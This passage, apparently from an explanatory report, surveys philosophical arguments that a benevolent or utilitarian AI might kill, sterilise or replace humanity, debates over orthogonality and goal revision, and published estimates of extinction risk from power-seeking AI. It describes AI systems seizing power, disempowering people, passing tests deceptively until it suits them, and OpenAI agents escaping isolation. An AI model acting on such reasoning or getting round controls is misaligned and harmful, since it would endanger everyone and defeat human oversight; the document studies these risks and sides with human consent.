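Anti-natalists want people to stop having children, and they don't generally want to kill anyone. But if all births stopped today, humanity would die out in about 120 years, roughly the longest anyone has lived. The AI would have to persuade everyone to agree or sterilise them by force, and Metzinger expects people would immediately go to war with it. Force would also conflict with the AI's own values, because it wants to reduce frustrated preferences as well as pain, and many people badly want children. It might go ahead anyway if it thought one generation's frustration mattered less than all the suffering of later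 ones.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers discussed a more violent version of this argument long before Metzinger. Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the most happiness, a view called negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, asked readers to imagine a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before they die naturally. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so negative utilitarianism requires the ruler to use it. Smart considered this wicked. He thought traditional utilitarianism did better because it also counts the happiness in the lives the ruler would destroy.

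Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that traditional utilitarianism faces a parallel objection. It protects people only until somebody can replace them with beings who have more happiness in total. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live on | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
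| Kill everyone and create happier beings | 200 | 80 | 120 |

A negative utilitarian would choose the second option, and a traditional utilitarian would choose the third, which the negative utilitarian ranks last. Knutsson finds killing to create happiness harder to defend than killing to prevent suffering, which most people accept in some cases, such as putting down a badly injured animal. His comparison will not persuade everyone, since he also believes that no experience is ever better than neutral. But he is right that both theories can recommend killing everyone.

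Utilitarians often answer that killing everyone would almost never be the best choice in practice. Knutsson reviews several reasons. Other people's cooperation is useful, so their wishes are worth accommodating. Plans to kill everyone are hard to carry out. Even if one succeeded, creatures that suffer might evolve again. The first two reasons would matter much less to a superintelligence that already controlled the world, and it could stay around to prevent such creatures from evolving again.

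Another answer is that people get better results by following firm rules against killing than by calculating the consequences each time. Knutsson points out that such rules are justified only by their results, and a utilitarian would especially want to calculate when the stakes are this high.

Rights offer firmer protection. According to the website Socrethics, some philosophers who want to minimise suffering add human rights as a side constraint, which limits what anyone may do to achieve that aim. An AI with this constraint couldn't kill people or sterilise them by force, however much suffering that would prevent, but it could still try to talk them out of having children.

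### The case for replacing humanity

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humans should go extinct, but without anyone being killed. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we could leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty and the decline that comes with age. These creatures would have much better lives than we do and might use fewer resources.

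Shiller then argues that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. Most people accept that we shouldn't ruin the climate for our own gain. But a different climate policy would lead to different people being born, so ruining the climate can't be wrong because it makes particular individuals worse off than they would have been. It must be wrong because we chose a future with worse lives over one with better lives. If so, Shiller sees no good reason to object to making the future worse but not care about making it better. He concludes that once we can create beings with much better lives, we should let them replace us.

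Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could fade away as each generation had fewer children. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would take about

$$\log_2(8\times10^9) \approx 33$$

generations to disappear, or around a thousand years.

One objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks that it would be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolved for other purposes, and that humans would still need a lot of land and food. Another objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could be more diverse than we are, and that a few small human communities would be enough if our species has value in itself, so his proposal need not lead to extinction.

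Shiller accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The assumption about consciousness is an obvious candidate. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the new creatures feel anything. Their lives would have to be more than ten times as good as ours for the exchange to be worthwhile on average, and there would be a 90% chance that nobody was left to enjoy anything. Waiting for better evidence would do little harm by comparison.

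Some philosophers also deny that creating happy beings makes the world better. Thorstad cites Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for this view. It gives us little reason to make way for artificial creatures, because they lose nothing if nobody builds them. But future humans also lose nothing if they are never born, so the view protects people who are already alive much better than it protects the species. Shiller could also ask its supporters why it is wrong to ruin the climate for people who don't exist yet.

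### People who welcome AI successors

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson quotes, would be glad to see wiser and happier beings take our place. He expects genetically improved people to come first and artificial intelligences later, and imagines a night sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". Knutsson knows of nothing Tännsjö has written in favour of killing people to make room for such beings.

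Others welcome artificial successors without wanting humans to die out. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die.

These views become dangerous if someone who holds them gains the power to impose them. AI Impacts illustrates this with a utilitarian and a Christian who each see the other's ideal future as a disaster. The Christian might see a universe of Tännsjö's blissful robots as one without souls. An AI that adopted either ideal would be benevolent by its supporters' standards but could still endanger everyone else.

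### Would a wiser AI see that killing people is wrong?

If a superintelligence can reflect on ethics well enough to turn against humanity, it might also reflect well enough to give up a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this possibility to attack the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. On their reading, the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do, and the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal.

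Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence is general, they doubt the second premise, because a person raised to count grains of sand could come to question whether it was worth doing. If it is only instrumental, they doubt that it is enough to make an AI dangerous. A program that plays Go would have to look beyond the board to realise that it can't win if it is switched off. They ask why such a program couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

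The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence could consider the idea but would probably reject it. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it should nearly always keep its current goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued.

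Häggström allows for exceptions in which an AI would change its own goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip-maximizing AI switched to protecting ecosystems, and offer to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it agreed. The paperclip maximizer would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases that depend on an AI's surroundings to argue that some goals are unstable in some environments.

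Häggström's reply works for an AI that judges everything by one fixed standard. People don't seem to judge things this way, and an AI trained on their writing might not either. He also recognises that his argument fails if three disputed claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them, and any such mind that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if the first claim were 70% likely, and each of the others 70% likely given those before it, the chance of all three would be $0.7^3$, or about 34%.

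Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that people who rely on the third claim misunderstand moral internalism, the view that moral judgement is tied to motivation. On a common version of that view, a stronger desire can override a moral belief, as Bostrom suggested.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a different reason, from biology, to doubt that goals and intelligence are separate. It argues that intelligence involves values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This makes it plausible that an AI would pick up values along with its skills, but they might not be good for us, just as a leopard's values are not good for antelopes.

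Even the Tall Order would save people only if the moral truth were that they should survive. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that claim and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing of value. An AI that knew this would turn all the matter it could into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so we would all die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the AI converts the other hundred billion galaxies.

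An AI that was certain of this theory would have no moral reason to accept the compromise, but one that had doubts might. Let $p$ be its confidence that only pleasure matters, $g$ the value of the extra pleasure it could produce with the resources people need, and $w$ how bad it would be to kill everyone if people have a right to live. Treating $g$ and $w$ as measured on the same scale, killing everyone looks better only if

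$$p \times g > (1-p)\times w.$$

An AI that was 99% sure it should kill people to create more pleasure would still spare them if killing them wrongly would be more than 99 times as bad as forgoing that pleasure. But philosophers don't agree on how to compare what is at stake under different moral theories, so whether we live could depend on the method of comparison the AI chose.

### Would an AI that revises its goals be safer?

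Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a useful way to think about how an AI's goal may change as it reflects, before becoming stable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the AI could settle on almost any goal, while under the Tall Order it could settle only on what morality requires. There might also be a limited number of stable goals, in which case developers would have to start the AI close to a good one.

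Whether revision helps depends partly on how good the original goal was. Suppose that each time an AI reconsiders its goal, a safe goal has a 1% chance of becoming dangerous and a dangerous goal has a 4% chance of becoming safe. Wherever it starts, in the long run its goal will be safe

$$\frac{0.04}{0.01+0.04} = 80\%$$

of the time. That would be an improvement if training produced safe goals only half the time, but a step backwards if training nearly always worked.

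An AI whose goals can change could adopt a dangerous goal and kill everyone before it changes back, and extinction can't be undone. If an AI with a safe goal has a 1% chance of adopting a dangerous one each time it reconsiders, the chance that it does so at least once in a hundred reconsiderations is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Goals that can change are therefore more reassuring in an AI that has to ask people before it acts.

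Gloor asks whether people who used an AI to examine their values would let it reach a verdict like the one Metzinger describes, or would rule that out in advance. Ruling it out could make the AI repeat a moral mistake that people have not noticed. He prefers a compromise between people's values that has the broadest possible support, which would probably exclude universal anti-natalism. People could then let the AI argue for any conclusion, as long as it needed their consent to act on it. The AI would have to be unable to revise that consent requirement.

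## How likely is human extinction from AI, and who says so?

AI has never caused an extinction, so every published probability of one rests on somebody's judgement rather than on past cases. The figures are hard to compare because some cover only the death of every human, some include human disempowerment, and others cover any disaster that kills at least a million people.

### Carlsmith's six premises

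In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) bases his estimate on six premises about the period up to 2070. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

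| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
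| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The overall probability is therefore

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05.$$

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The first premise looks more likely to be true now than it did in 2021. Someone who was certain of it and kept his other five probabilities would get 7.9%.

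The argument depends on training failure at premise 3. Carlsmith expects developers to keep choosing systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding what those systems aim for. If training reliably produced the goals developers intended, premise 3 would mostly fail, though an AI that faithfully pursued an incomplete goal could still seek power in ways nobody intended. But Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. His 5% therefore doesn't cover orders to kill people, coups or wars between states with obedient AI, and rejecting premise 3 is not by itself a reason to worry less about them.

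Carlsmith's 5% also includes outcomes that people could survive, because he defines an existential catastrophe as a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures. Multiplying his 5.4% for disempowerment by Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time gives a probability of extinction of roughly 1.4%.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Critics of long arguments like this one worry about what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Ten steps at 80% each have an 11% chance of all happening, while ten steps at 95% have a 60% chance.

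People may also forget that the steps are linked. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and that controlling AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying 60% by itself five times gives about 8%. But the correct answer is

$$0.5\times 0.9^5 + 0.5\times 0.3^5 \approx 0.30.$$

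It is a mistake to keep using 60% for the second step. If the first step has happened, control is more likely to be hard, so the chance of the second step rises to 75%. Davila Montenegro (2026) also warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are linked.

Carlsmith discusses both problems. He rewrote his argument with only three premises and again got about 5%, though this is a weak check because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide necessary steps. Multiplying the probabilities is right if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but it is hard to know whether anyone has managed that.

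Carlsmith's product is also a lower limit, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

When there are several separate routes to extinction, their probabilities roughly add up. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that there are five independent routes with a 2% chance each. The chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is

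$$1-0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%.$$

If perfect training closed one of these routes, the other four would still give 7.8%.

The real routes are unlikely to be independent. Very fast progress in AI would make takeover, misuse and war all more likely, and so would a race between governments. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a world like that, in which each route has a 10% chance, and that otherwise no route leads to extinction. Each route still has a 2% chance overall, but the total falls to

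$$0.2\times(1-0.9^5) \approx 8.2\%.$$

If the five routes only occurred together, the total would be 2%. But a change that makes one route less likely can make another more likely. For example, more obedient AI would be less likely to take over but more useful to a murderer. If no two routes could occur together, the total would be 10%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In one 2023 question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents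 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question.

AI Impacts carried out the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled from 5%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

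None of these figures is a probability of extinction alone, since the questions also covered disempowerment or other outcomes as bad.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, but only about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked the similar question of when every occupation would be automated, they didn't put the chance at 50% until 2098. Small changes to the extinction question might also change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AI forecasting, lists framing and the choice of respondents among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

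Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 survey framed the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to criticism of the surveys in general, arguing that people underrate the surveys' method because they misunderstand it. Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. That is compatible with a median of 10%, since someone can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

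Other groups give very different answers. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave a median of around 50%, but its members had chosen to attend. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

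*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. The models' agreement with the researchers is poor evidence that either group is right, because the models have probably learned from text that discusses the surveys.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity up to 2100. The participants included experts on the risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as near 3%, which was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. For a catastrophe from AI that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' median was 12% and the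 superforecasters' was about 2%.

The two groups debated for months without coming much closer together. Both also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The experts expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and the superforecasters in about 2035, but AI systems did it in 2025. This is a reason to distrust both groups' sense of timing, but it isn't evidence about whether a more capable AI would kill everyone.

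A newer survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
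| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so more than seven billion could survive such a catastrophe. In 2022 the experts thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of this size. If the same ratio held now, the 10% chance of catastrophe in the bottom row would correspond to a 2.5% chance of extinction.

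The estimates depend heavily on how the harm is defined. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and according to IDM, they judged 18 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or $100 billion in losses and no deaths.

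### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not the company's estimate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance "doesn't seem unreasonable to me".

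Hubinger's 10% is a much stronger claim than the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, because he meant the death of everyone by a given date, while the survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment. Even assuming rapid progress, the forecasting panel's median expert gave at most half Hubinger's probability to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

Hubinger called the extinction risk from present models "low" in a follow-up quoted in the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. He is worried about superintelligence that results from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now". According to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he also said that things could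 be out of control by the end of 2027, which is a prediction about control rather than deaths. Christiano similarly said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Palisade Research then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade itself says the sample is unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade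 found the interviewees through its own contacts, and many of them work on safety.

### Are the warnings unscientific or self-interested?

Davila Montenegro, a physicist, sees good reasons to study catastrophic risks from AI but no evidence that justifies presenting extinction within four years as established science. He thinks a credible forecast should state its assumptions and explain which observations would change it. A short social media post like Hubinger's does neither. Carlsmith's report states its assumptions much more fully, and readers can replace any of his probabilities with their own. But forecasters can't be expected to give an observed frequency for extinction, since none can exist before it happens.

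Another objection is that no realistic path leads from present systems to extinction. The optimists described by the Los Angeles Times argue that even the strongest AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, 52% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. But Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% of the same group thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The need for a breakthrough is reassuring only if the breakthrough is far away, and AI systems may help to find it.

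Some people suspect that AI companies benefit from the alarm. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times reports that cynics suggest leading companies want regulation that would keep out new competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

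This is a good reason not to accept a number just because an insider gives it. It explains Hubinger's statement less well, since he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. It can't explain the survey results, because most of the researchers surveyed have nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest alternative to this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades and with people still in charge.

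Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage takes time. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. An AI might therefore score very well on tests long before anyone let it run a power grid.

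Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's capability from its power. They argue that people can stay safe without making an AI less intelligent if they can limit what it has access to, audit its work and build in ways to stop it. Engineers already use similar methods to control other dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI that could turn the world into paperclips would first have to prove itself in less important jobs, and that nobody would promote a system that misread its instructions so badly. They don't claim to have ruled out catastrophe. They consider the risk too speculative to base policy on a probability, and they prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens.

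In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that people are already adopting AI quickly, including in professions where mistakes can do serious harm. They also think AI could speed up AI research before the rest of the economy adapts. If so, the slow spread of AI through hospitals and factories would be weak evidence about how soon an AI company might have a superintelligence on its own computers.

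Requiring an AI to prove itself before people trust it protects well against a stupid AI, but much less against a patient one like Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, which would pass every test for as long as that served its goal. The requirement also helps less against misuse, because someone who wants to kill people with an AI wouldn't make it earn anyone else's trust.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to each side. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and failed, so one of the leading AI companies lacked the reliable controls that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on. But the attack was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI responded by promising stricter monitoring and temporarily pausing the training of a powerful model. People have usually made new technologies safer by responding to accidents in this way, which works only while the accidents are small enough to learn from.
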